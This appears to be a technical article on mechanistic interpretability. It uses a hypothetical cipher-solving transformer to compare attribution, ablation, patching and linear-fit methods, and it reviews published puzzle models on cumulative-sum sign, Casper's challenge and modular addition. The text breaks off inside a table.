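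The early MLP has the opposite problem, because direct attribution gives its pair detectors no credit. They work at the letters' own positions, and their results reach the final space only through the second attention layer. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, only a component at the same position as the answer can affect it directly. Direct attribution therefore credits the detectors' work to the heads that carry the results.

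Layer normalisation causes a further error because the method treats σ as fixed, although every component affects it. As a simplified example, suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the first entry of the result is the logit for the right shift. That logit is 3/5 = 0.6. A component that wrote the 4 gets a direct attribution of zero. But if we remove that component, the vector becomes (3, 0), its length drops to 3, and the logit rises to 1, so the component was lowering the logit by 0.4.

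In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They computed each head's exact direct effect by subtracting its output from the final vector and normalising again. Direct logit attribution differed from the exact effect by 49 percent of that effect's average size. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing each varying divisor with a constant, which raised the loss only slightly and reduced the error to zero.

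They also examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons affect all logits about equally and work by changing the normalisation divisor. Replacing their activations with averages raised the loss in the original model but not in the version without normalisation. A cipher solver's late MLP could use the same mechanism to lower the model's confidence when it has seen only a few letters, and this would hardly show up in direct attribution. Calculating the exact direct effect takes almost no compute in a model this small, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

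### Contributions that are only noise

A component can add to a logit without improving the answer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied this in a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. They split each logit into contributions from a direct path from the current token, an attention path and an MLP path. These contributions add up exactly because the model has no layer normalisation.

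In one example, the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". None of the three paths ranks "E" first. The top token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" scores fairly high on all three, so it comes first when the scores are added. The prediction therefore can't be attributed to attention or the MLP alone.

The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference. The model's 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and strengthening one connection in training can also strengthen useless ones. Interference does little harm because other paths usually outweigh it.

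To find interference, the researchers score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove it. If a weight adds an amount a to the logit of answer j, and j has probability p, removing the weight changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−a))) + a · [j is correct]

where the bracket is 1 if j is the right answer and 0 if not. Suppose that a cipher solver's table has an entry by which the letter h adds 1 to the logit for shift 3, and that shift 3 has a probability of 0.2. Removing the entry raises the loss by 0.865 if shift 3 is right and lowers it by 0.135 if it is wrong. At that probability, the entry helps on average only if shift 3 is right more than 13.5 percent of the time. An investigator could do this calculation for all 702 entries in a path's table.

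Turner and colleagues replaced their model's MLP with a transcoder and expanded the model into 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only about 0.01. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but further down the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. A weight's size was a poor guide to how effective it was or whether it helped. Nearly half of the weights they sampled helped on average, which leaves far too many to read. The results for the MLP path depend on how well the transcoder imitates the MLP, and the scores leave out the transcoder's errors.

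A cipher solver has only 27 characters and 26 answers, so it should have less interference, especially if its residual stream has more dimensions than that. In a narrow solver, a large entry that doesn't fit the pattern of shifted rows may be noise and serve no purpose.

### Reading out an answer before and after the MLP

An investigator can also apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this just before and just after an MLP shows how the MLP changes the provisional answer.

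*From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* compares readouts from before and after the MLP in a model that reverses a list and adds 1 to each number, mod 4. At one position where the right answer is 2, the readout before the MLP gives 0 the highest probability (0.48), and the readout after it gives 2 the highest (0.62). But at two of the four positions that the tutorial prints, the right number already ranks first before the MLP. The tutorial also skips the final layer normalisation, which can change both the ranking and the probabilities.

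For the last MLP in a network, reading out early is the same as setting that MLP's output to zero, apart from any constant the layer always adds. The tutorial's accuracy of 17.67 percent without the MLP therefore also indicates how often the early readout is right over the whole test set, which is much less often than the four printed positions suggest. If the tutorial counts accuracy number by number, 17.67 percent is below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. In that case, the vector before the MLP often points to a wrong answer rather than just lacking the right one.

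Training doesn't require the unembedding to produce a meaningful prediction from an intermediate vector. In our cipher solver, the first attention layer copies the previous letter to each position, and the pair detectors depend on these copies. A readout at the final space just after this step could still look like a random guess.

### Removing a part and choosing what replaces it

Ablation removes a component's output and measures the damage. Something has to take the place of that output, and the choice affects the result.

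| Type of ablation | Replacement | Risk in a cipher solver |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Later layers may never have received such an input |
| Mean | The average output over many texts | It keeps whatever those texts have in common |
| Resample | The output from another text | It brings in evidence for the other text's shift |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | It takes extra training to find |

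*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value that can take a model far from its usual states, and that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the texts. For the cipher, an average over texts that all have shift 3 would still contain evidence of that shift, so the investigator has to average over all 26 shifts equally.

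Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts information that misleads it. Only the damage from deletion measures how important a layer was. If we replace an attention layer's output on a text with shift 3 with its output on a text with shift 9, we cause both kinds of damage, because we delete the evidence for 3 and insert evidence for 9.

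"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proposed optimal ablation to keep spoofing as small as possible, and tested it on GPT-2 Small using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and one gives the other an apple. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so the extra damage from the other three came from misleading replacements. For a cipher solver, it is reasonable to start by replacing a component's output with its average over all shifts, then check the result with optimal ablation.

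Ablation also changes the divisor in layer normalisation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that if removing a head from the last layer changes the divisor from S to S′, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

where ΔD is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose that the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. With the same divisor, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31, and if S/S′ is 1.06, it rises by 0.07, so a helpful head appears harmful.

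Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For another head, they looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75 percent under mean ablation and on 90.66 percent under resampling. They recommend either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

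### When later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Direct attribution and ablation therefore gave different results for which layers were important.

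Rushing and Nanda illustrate the MLP's part in this with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Direct attribution gives the earlier component x. Removing it also stops the later subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the later component's response. When they removed single heads in several families of models, later components compensated, although usually incompletely and by amounts that varied greatly from token to token. They attribute up to about 30 percent of this compensation to layer normalisation, and some of the rest to a few neurons that stop subtracting.

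All these models have more than a hundred million parameters. A cipher solver with four heads may compensate less for an ablation because it has fewer other components that could take over. An investigator can check this by comparing the direct contributions of all later components before and after the ablation.

### Dividing the gain between two parts

Even without compensation, removing one part at a time doesn't divide the work cleanly. The accuracies below are invented.

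| | Without the MLPs | With the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| With attention | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Without attention or the MLPs, the solver's accuracy is 0.04, which is chance for 26 possible shifts. The MLPs alone do no better, because the only character they can use is the final space. Attention alone reaches 0.60 by comparing letter frequencies, and attention and the MLPs together reach 0.98.

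Removing attention from the full model lowers accuracy by 0.94, and removing the MLPs instead lowers it by 0.38. These drops add up to 1.32, although the full model's accuracy is only 0.94 above guessing. The sum includes the MLPs' 0.38 twice, because that gain depends on attention and is lost when either part is removed.

We can make the shares add up by averaging over the order in which we add the parts. Attention adds 0.56 if it comes first and 0.94 if it comes second, an average of 0.75. The MLPs add 0 if they come first and 0.38 if they come second, an average of 0.19. The two shares now sum to 0.94. This kind of average is called the Shapley value in game theory, and *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies it to attention heads. A solver with four heads and two MLPs has six parts, each of which can be on or off, so 64 measurements are enough to compute every part's share.

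The averages still don't identify a mechanism, because the same four accuracies could come from an early MLP that detects letter pairs or from a late one that corrects the scores of a narrow head. Splitting the joint gain of 0.38 equally between attention and the MLPs is a convention, and the shares would also change if we measured loss instead of accuracy or chose another type of ablation.

Removing attention at only some positions gives more detail. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) suppresses attention and MLP contributions separately in language models. One version suppresses attention's output everywhere except at the final position. In our solver, this would disable the pair detectors by stopping the first layer from copying neighbouring letters, but the second layer could still average the letters at the final space. The paper's results fit a division in which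 attention mainly integrates context, and MLPs mainly refine each position and stabilise the output. It presents this division as a working model, not a strict separation.

### Freezing the attention patterns

If accuracy drops when we remove the early MLP, there are two possible reasons. The second attention layer may be missing information that it normally copies, such as the detected pairs. Or it may attend to the wrong positions, for instance because it relied on the MLP to mark where words begin.

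To test whether the MLP affects where the heads attend or produces results that they copy, we can record the attention weights in a normal run and reuse them in the run without the MLP, as in the frozen runs that Elhage and colleagues describe. If accuracy recovers, the MLP was mainly affecting where the heads attend. If it stays low, the heads were copying the MLP's results.

Freezing the attention patterns also simplifies the algebra, because it makes the attention layers linear. If we freeze the normalisation divisors as well, only the MLPs remain nonlinear, and we can split each MLP's input exactly into contributions from the paths that lead to it.

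However, frozen attention weights carry information from the normal run. If a head attends strongly to enciphered copies of "the", the positions it selects depend on what the MLP detected. A solver without an MLP could then score well using attention weights it could not have computed. High accuracy in this test therefore doesn't show that attention can do the task alone.

### Patching between two shifts

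Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching can test whether it carries the shift. The test uses one message enciphered twice, so that "the" becomes "wkh" at shift 3 and "cqn" at shift 9. The two texts have the same underlying words and spaces, so only the shift differs. The researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer moves from 3 towards 9.

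Let L be the logit for shift 9 minus the logit for shift 3. A convenient score is

(L_patched − L_3) / (L_9 − L_3)

where L_3 and L_9 are the values from the two normal runs. The score is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if the answer changes completely.

In the earlier case, attention gives the right shift a lead of 2 and the late MLP adds 2 more. If the other shift is the closest rival, L is −4 on the first text and +4 on the second. If we patch the second attention layer's output and let the MLP respond, L becomes +4 and the score is 1. If we patch only the late MLP's output, attention still contributes −2 while the MLP contributes +2, so L is 0 and the score is 0.5. The scores add up to 1.5 because part of attention's effect passes through the MLP.

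Path patching separates attention's direct effect on the output from its effect through the MLP. Sending the new attention output only to the unembedding, while keeping the MLP's output from the first run, gives a score of 0.5. Sending it only to the MLP also gives 0.5. These scores add up to 1 if layer normalisation doesn't interfere.

Versions of path patching differ in which components they hold fixed, so it is important to check. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the technique, freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs and layer normalisation. Its "direct" effect of a head on the logits therefore includes anything that passes through later MLPs. In our example, that effect would be 1 instead of 0.5. This is fine for studying how heads interact, but separating attention from MLPs requires freezing the MLPs too.

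*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of paths. To test whether the cipher solver depends only on paths that avoid the MLPs, an investigator could replace the contributions of all other paths with those from a text with a different shift. If the answers change, the solver also depends on some of the replaced paths.

*First Attentions Last* (2025) reports a similar experiment on an image classifier. Removing the direct link from each attention layer to the MLP just after it reduced accuracy much less than removing attention altogether, though the difference was smaller in smaller models. The MLPs still received the output of earlier attention layers, so they may still have depended on attention.

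The direction of patching matters too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a component's activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore an answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. For the cipher, the corrupted text could be random letters, which have no shift to find. If two heads each supply enough evidence on their own, each will appear sufficient but neither will appear necessary.

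*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists redundant circuits of this kind among the reasons patching can mislead. Another reason is that the patched value may not fit its new surroundings, as when the MLP's output indicates shift 9 and everything else indicates shift 3. The behaviour may also depend on many activations at once. For example, patching the early MLP at a single letter would have little effect because the evidence is spread over the whole text. A circuit is well supported, according to the book, if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the results hold on new examples.

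### Replacing the MLP with its best linear fit

An MLP may do something useful that doesn't need its nonlinearity. To find out, record the MLP's inputs x and outputs y at many positions and choose the matrix A and vector b that minimise the average of |y − Ax − b|². The solution is

A = Cov(y, x) · Cov(x, x)⁻¹, b = mean(y) − A · mean(x)

provided that the covariance matrix of the inputs has an inverse. Then run the model with Ax + b in place of the MLP. Mean ablation is the special case in which A is zero, so the accuracy that the linear fit recovers beyond mean ablation is work that a matrix could do. If nothing is lost, the investigator can multiply the matrices through and read the model almost as if it had no MLP.

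Accuracy after the replacement is a better test than the share of variance that the fit explains, which can be misleading. One example is the pair neuron ReLU(a + x − 1), where x again stands for a single letter. If each of its two letters is present half the time, independently of the other, the best linear fit is a/2 + x/2 − 1/4, which explains two thirds of the neuron's variance. But when the second attention layer averages this fit over a text, the result depends only on how often each letter occurs, so everything the neuron added is lost. If each letter is present one time in 26, the best fit explains only 7 percent of the variance.

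*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives linear and quadratic fits directly from an MLP's weights, assuming its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For networks trained on images of handwritten digits, quadratic fits explained well over 95 percent of the variance. Misleading images built from the fits also fooled the original networks, so the fits had captured something the networks used. The paper doesn't test transformers, and codes for single letters are far from Gaussian, so the fit for a cipher solver should use recorded activations instead.

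Quadratic fits are useful for the cipher because they can exactly represent the pair neuron's output, the product a · x. A neuron that detects a three-letter word needs a product of three inputs. If a linear fit fails and a quadratic one succeeds, the MLP is therefore probably combining letters in pairs. With 32 inputs and 128 neurons, the number of coefficients the paper's method needs grows from about 131,000 for a quadratic fit to 4.2 million for a cubic one.

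### Retraining without the MLP

To find out whether the architecture needs an MLP, we have to train another model without one. Removing the MLPs also reduces the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the number of nonlinear steps, so whether the comparison is fair depends on which of these we hold equal.

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) compared small language models with and without MLP layers in three ways. They trained an attention-only model with 20 layers and 24 million parameters and compared it with standard models of different sizes. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model, because the best rates differed by a factor of two and a shared rate would have favoured one type.

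| What the standard model matches | Its layers | Its parameters | Its advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.47 |
| Training computation | 9 | 43 million | 0.26 |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.006 |

Most of what the standard models gained from their MLPs thus came from having more parameters, which attention layers could use almost as well. The last figure comes from two pairs of training runs that agreed closely. In a third pair, the attention-only model did better after the standard model's training became unstable. The attention-only models' remaining disadvantage was concentrated on words that were hard to predict from the earlier text, where a model must rely on knowledge stored in its weights. The researchers predicted a larger gap of 0.02 to 0.05 on educational web pages, and measured 0.040.

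In a small cipher solver, an MLP of the usual size has about as many weights as two attention layers, so a fair test would replace each MLP with two more attention layers. Deleting the MLPs would remove both a nonlinear function and capacity, and we couldn't separate the effects of the two. We can't predict from the language-model results which model would do better. In the smallest pair that Ndubuaku and colleagues trained, the attention-only model had the lower loss, because its standard counterpart had only two layers.

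Dong, Noci and Khodak (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, used a milder intervention, keeping all the parts but leaving some at their random starting values during training. Models with untrained query and key weights still formed induction heads and were competitive at language modelling. The researchers conclude that attention is largely responsible for reasoning from context, while MLPs store knowledge together with attention. A cipher solver that counts letters should work especially well even with untrained query and key weights. If these weights start small, attention is nearly uniform, which is what letter counting requires.

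Retraining a model without MLPs doesn't show how the original works, because the new model may learn a different method. Suppose our hypothetical solver drops from 0.98 to 0.60 when its MLPs are removed, but an attention-only solver of the same size reaches 0.95 after training. The original solver then depends on its MLPs, although the task hardly requires them. Even this conclusion needs several runs of each kind, because a single pair could differ by chance.

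## Two puzzle models whose MLP did little

In two puzzles from 2023, the model uses its MLP for something simple. Both models have one attention layer followed by one MLP layer. In the first, a solver could remove the MLP and keep every answer right by adjusting the other weights. In the second, the MLP does something almost as simple, but removing it would leave the attention layer with a problem that fixed attention weights can't solve.

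### Reading the sign of a running total

In *Mech Interp Challenge* (November 2023), McDougall presented a model that reads a list of whole numbers and classifies the running total at each position as negative, zero or positive. For the list 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1, the running totals are 0, 1, −2, 0, 1 and 2, so the correct answers are zero, positive, negative, zero, positive and positive. The model has no layer normalisation at the end.

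According to McDougall's solution, its single head uses uniform attention, as a letter-counting cipher solver would. Its OV circuit turns each number s into s · u, where u is one fixed direction in the residual stream. After n numbers, the head therefore writes

(1/n) · (s_1 + … + s_n) · u

which is the mean of the numbers times u. The lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 have totals of 4 and 8, but both have a mean of 4/3, so the head's output is the same for both. Unlike in the cipher, this does no harm, because dividing a total by n never changes its sign.

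Wilhelm, in *How a Transformer Computes the Cumulative Sum Sign*, his entry for the puzzle, proves that an attention layer with equal weights is equivalent to one linear map applied to the mean of its inputs. His textbook chapter *Attention* gives the derivation. If the head also has bias vectors b_V and b_O, its output is

Σ_j A_j · W_O (W_V x_j + b_V) + b_O = W_O W_V (Σ_j A_j x_j) + W_O b_V + b_O

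because the attention weights A_j sum to 1. When they are all equal, the sum in brackets is the mean of the inputs. The same identity holds for a cipher solver's head with uniform attention.

### What the MLP does to the average

McDougall found that the unembedding's direction for "positive" lies close to u, and its direction for "negative" lies close to the opposite of u. A higher mean raises the logit for "positive" and lowers the logit for "negative". Without the MLP, this alone gives the model more than 50 percent accuracy, but the model usually answers "zero" when the mean is close to zero.

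The MLP corrects this. Neurons 0, 1, 3 and 4 detect a positive mean, raise the logit for "positive" and lower the one for "negative". Neurons 2 and 7 do the reverse when the mean is negative.

As an invented example, let m be the mean, and suppose that the logits before the MLP are 4m for "positive", 0.4 for "zero" and −4m for "negative". "Positive" then has the highest logit only if m is above 0.1. A total of 1 after 20 numbers gives m = 0.05 and logits of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2, so the model wrongly answers "zero". Now add a neuron that computes ReLU(20m), and add its output to the logit for "positive" and subtract it from the one for "negative". At m = 0.05 the neuron outputs 1, the logits become 1.2, 0.4 and −1.2, and the model correctly answers "positive". A second neuron, ReLU(−20m), does the same for negative means, with the signs reversed. If m is exactly 0, both neurons output 0 and "zero"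 still has the highest logit.

In the idealised version, the two neurons together add ReLU(20m) − ReLU(−20m) to the logit for "positive". This equals 20m for every m, so the MLP only amplifies m, and a linear model could add the same amount without it. McDougall describes the real neurons' behaviour as sharply nonlinear, and their combined output may not be exactly linear.

### Removing the MLP and designing a smaller circuit

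Suppose that a model without an MLP has the logits am, c and −am. After n numbers, the smallest mean other than 0 is 1/n in size. If lists have at most N numbers, the model gets every answer right as long as

0 < c < a/N

As with the hand-built cipher solver, multiplying a and c by the same number changes no answers but has a large effect on the loss. Take N = 20 and a total of 1 after 20 numbers:

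| | Logits (positive, zero, negative) | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, c = 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| a = 400, c = 10 | 20, 10, −20 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Wilhelm built two models without an MLP. For the first, he removed the trained model's MLP and rewired the remaining weights by hand, keeping 100 percent accuracy. For the second, he designed a new attention-only circuit with just 38 weights, and its loss was lower than the trained model's. McDougall reported that an MLP-free solution of Wilhelm's had 100 percent accuracy at a higher loss than the original, and said he wouldn't have predicted this. He was presumably referring to the rewired model, since the 38-weight circuit had a lower loss.

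The table shows that a model without an MLP can have perfect accuracy with either a high or a low loss. It also suggests why training produced an MLP that amplifies. Weight decay penalises large weights, and several moderate weights in a row can produce a large factor with a smaller penalty than a single large weight. For example, a single weight of 100 has a square of 10,000, while two weights of 10 multiply to the same factor and have squares that add up to only 200. Nobody has tested whether this is the reason.

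Skip connections add the current token's vector to each layer's output, so the current number's embedding could also count twice, as in the cipher solver. After +3 and −2, the total is 1 and the mean is 0.5. If the current −2 reached the logits at the same strength as the mean, the sum would be −1.5 and the answer would be "negative". Wilhelm devotes an appendix to a 38-weight design with skip connections.

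Deleting the MLP showed that the trained model relied on it, but the rewired model could do the task without one. The same rewiring should work on a cipher solver whose MLP only amplifies letter-frequency scores, but not on one whose MLP detects letter pairs.

### A rule that nobody chose for its simplicity

The other model is a transformer from a pair of challenges that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posed in February 2023. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* argues that researchers often pick models and tasks that suit their methods. Casper therefore trained two small networks, the transformer and an image classifier, on rules of his own, kept the rules secret and asked others to recover them. Solvers found the image classifier's rule.

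The transformer reads two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, followed by a third token that never changes. At the third token, it answers 0 or 1. It has eight attention heads, 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and no layer normalisation. Casper trained the model on about half of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, and it classifies 98.6 percent of all pairs correctly.

Casper later published the rule. It starts with z = 0 and applies four steps in order:

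| Condition | Change to z |
|---|---|
| x² < 200√y | add 3 |
| y² < 600√x | subtract 2 |
| always | round x^1.5 down, take the result mod 8, subtract 5 and add what remains to z |
| y < 133 − x and z < −3 | add 5.5 |

The label is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For x = 40, this gives 0 for every y up to 64 and 1 from 65 onwards. For x = 56, it gives 1 for every y up to 67 and 0 from 68 onwards.

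### The classes were already apart before the MLP

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) first fixed each head's attention weights at their average over all pairs. The model still gave its original answer for 92.9 percent of pairs and the correct answer for 92.7 percent, so they concluded that it barely uses attention.

That conclusion applies only to changes in the attention weights from one input to another. The heads still have to bring x and y to the third token, or the MLP there would receive the same vector for every pair. Freezing the weights also raised the error rate from 1.4 to 7.3 percent, so the changes matter for some pairs.

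With the weights frozen, the vector that enters the MLP is the sum of a constant, a vector that depends on x, and a vector that depends on y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted the first two components, the pairs that the model labels 1 lay in one corner, which two straight lines could separate from the rest. Each line corresponds to a direction in the residual stream and a threshold. Predicting 1 when a vector passes both thresholds matched the original model on 97.4 percent of pairs and the frozen one on 97.9 percent.

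Along either direction, the score is a number for x plus a number for y, so four lists of 114 numbers describe most of what the frozen model does. The lists look like memorised shapes, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw no sign that the model had learned Casper's equations.

What remains for the MLP is to combine the two tests with an AND. Let α and β be the amounts by which the two scores exceed their thresholds. The label should be 1 only if both are positive, and no linear readout can ensure this. The points (5, −1) and (−1, 5) should both get 0, while (2, 2), halfway between them, should get 1. But a linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so if both ends are below zero, the midpoint is too. One neuron solves the problem:

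β − ReLU(β − α)

This is always the smaller of α and β, so it is positive exactly when both are.

In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) trained a linear classifier on the vectors entering the MLP, and it reproduced only 85.2 percent of the model's answers. The low figure surprised him because his earlier plots had shown the classes clearly separated. The two findings are compatible because the boundary between the classes bends, and a linear classifier cannot follow the bend.

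The rows for x = 40 and x = 56 show that the task requires a nonlinear step. With frozen attention and no MLP, the model's score for label 1 would have the form g(x) + h(y). Getting x = 40 right requires h(100) > h(10), because the label changes from 0 to 1 as y rises, but getting x = 56 right requires h(10) > h(100). No weights can satisfy both, so Wilhelm's kind of rewiring, in which a fixed average feeds a linear readout, is impossible here. An attention-only model would need attention weights that change with x and y.

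### How well the AND explanation did in tests

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn added random vectors to the MLP's input and checked whether the model's answer changed when a point crossed one of their two lines. It did for small additions, but this pattern soon broke down as the additions grew. They thought the failure was reasonable because large additions produce inputs the MLP never received in training, and because the MLP only approximates an AND.

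Their main test was causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in values from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap makes no difference. If only two directions matter, the model should perform as well with random values in the other 126. If all that matters is which side of a threshold a value falls on, replacing it with another value on the same side shouldn't hurt performance either. If one of the two tests fails, the other's result shouldn't matter, since the AND is false either way.

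| Values swapped | Original model | Frozen attention |
|---|---|---|
| All but three directions | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All but two directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| The same, plus values on the same side of each threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| Every swap that the explanation allows | 94.1% | 88.8% |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn label these figures as shares of correct answers, with a maximum of 98.6 percent for the original model and 92.9 percent for the frozen one. But one of the original model's results is 99.3 percent, which exceeds its maximum. In their summary, they instead describe the measure as agreement with the original model's answers, and 92.9 percent does match the frozen model's figure for agreement. On that measure, the original model's maximum is 100 percent, and the full set of swaps lowers the score by about 6 points, not the 4 they report.

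Even with that correction, an AND of two scores explains most of the answers. But the swaps start at the MLP's input, so they don't test the account of how the embeddings and attention heads produce it.

### Solved, with an asterisk

Casper accepted the solution but added an asterisk, because it explained how the model works without recovering the labelling rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had argued that nobody could read the rule from the weights, since the model had memorised much of the data and interpolated between nearby points. They didn't count this as a failure, because they aimed to explain the model.

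Casper agreed in part. He could have insisted on the rule, but thought the solution left little reasonable room for improvement. He also considered the result a counterexample to the hope that networks generally learn something like a compact program. If a network interpolates, we may learn little about the subject it was trained on from even an excellent account of its mechanism. By contrast, the cumulative-sum model's mean and sign test are a compact method that follows directly from the task.

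Casper was left wondering why the model makes its mistakes near the curved boundaries, yet learned the irregular stripes from the mod 8 step very well. Part of the reason may be that the mod 8 step depends only on x. Each x has its own embedding vector and occurs in about 56 training pairs, so the model can memorise the step's effect for each x separately. The point where a curve crosses a row depends on both numbers, and the model has to estimate it if the training data omit the pairs next to it.

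### A second explanation of the same model

Goldstein thought the model did contain a coherent algorithm. For a given x, the labels follow one of six patterns as y rises: all 0, all 1, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 0 then 1 then 0, or 1 then 0 then 1. He proposed that the model learns a pattern and one or two cutoffs for each x, then compares y with the cutoffs. For x = 40, the cutoff is 64.5, and y − 64.5 is positive exactly where the label is 1.

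Goldstein first showed that a transformer could work this way by setting the weights of one by hand. With two attention heads, 26 neurons and 30 dimensions, it classified all 12,769 pairs correctly. That doesn't establish that Casper's trained model uses the same method. A linear classifier applied to the hand-built model's vectors before the MLP reproduced 75.5 percent of that model's answers, compared with 85.2 percent for the trained model. A modified version of the hand-built model reached 84.0 percent, but the experiment left Goldstein slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

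He then looked for the method in the trained model's neurons. Of the four he picked, one pushes the answer toward 1 across whole rows, another pushes it toward 1 on the right of a row, and two push it toward 0 on the left and on the right. He added up these four neurons' contributions, ignoring the other 1,020 neurons and the direct path around the MLP, and matched the model's answer for 98.7 percent of pairs. The four are enough to reproduce nearly all the model's behaviour, but they may not be necessary, since he chose them deliberately and found many others with similar patterns.

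Goldstein also disagreed that attention held nothing of interest. When he froze all eight heads, agreement with the original model was 92.9 percent. Leaving head 2 free raised it to 97.1 percent, and leaving head 4 free as well raised it to 98.9 percent. Freezing these two heads therefore caused most of the disagreement. He thinks they carry an imprecise copy of y to the third token.

He wrote that if his explanation was right and the earlier one wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to detect the error. But the two explanations are more similar than they seem. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's tests have the form a(x) + b(y) > 0, or equivalently b(y) > −a(x). If b rises with y, each test gives every x its own cutoff for y. They had noticed that larger values of y tend to raise one of the two scores. Much of the scrubbing result could therefore support either explanation.

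Casper replied that he found the case for Goldstein's structure compelling, and that the two projects had produced fairly different pictures of the same process. Goldstein answered that the model could interpolate and still follow a coherent algorithm. It might learn the pattern for each x and interpolate only to estimate the cutoffs. This would fit its errors, because Goldstein found none for values of x whose labels never switch, and the most for those whose labels switch twice.

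## Modular addition: circuits in which the MLP does real work

Enciphering a letter with a known shift is addition modulo 26. Researchers have studied small transformers that do modular addition, usually with a prime modulus, more closely than models of almost any other task. They can now explain most of what the MLP does. In the cumulative-sum model, the MLP only amplified a number that attention had already computed. But a network that adds numbers as positions on a circle has to multiply, and the MLP seems to do most of that multiplication.

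### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The model reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the last position. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no layer normalisation. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs came close to 100 percent.

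The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The embedding stores the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn doesn't change the direction, just as adding 113 doesn't change a number modulo 113. On a circle for the alphabet with k = 1, neighboring letters are 13.8 degrees apart. The letter y, number 24, is at 332.3 degrees. A shift of 3 adds 41.5 degrees, giving 373.8, which is the same direction as 13.8 degrees, the position of b.

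The network has only the coordinates, not the angles themselves, so it has to combine them using two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and no linear layer can do that. The last step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each possible answer c, and the output weights can store them:

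cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 for the right answer, but with a single circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles with different values of k, because each circle gives near-top scores to different wrong answers. The model that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

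A sum of five such cosines explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. The researchers also replaced or removed parts of the model to test whether it depends on these waves:

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
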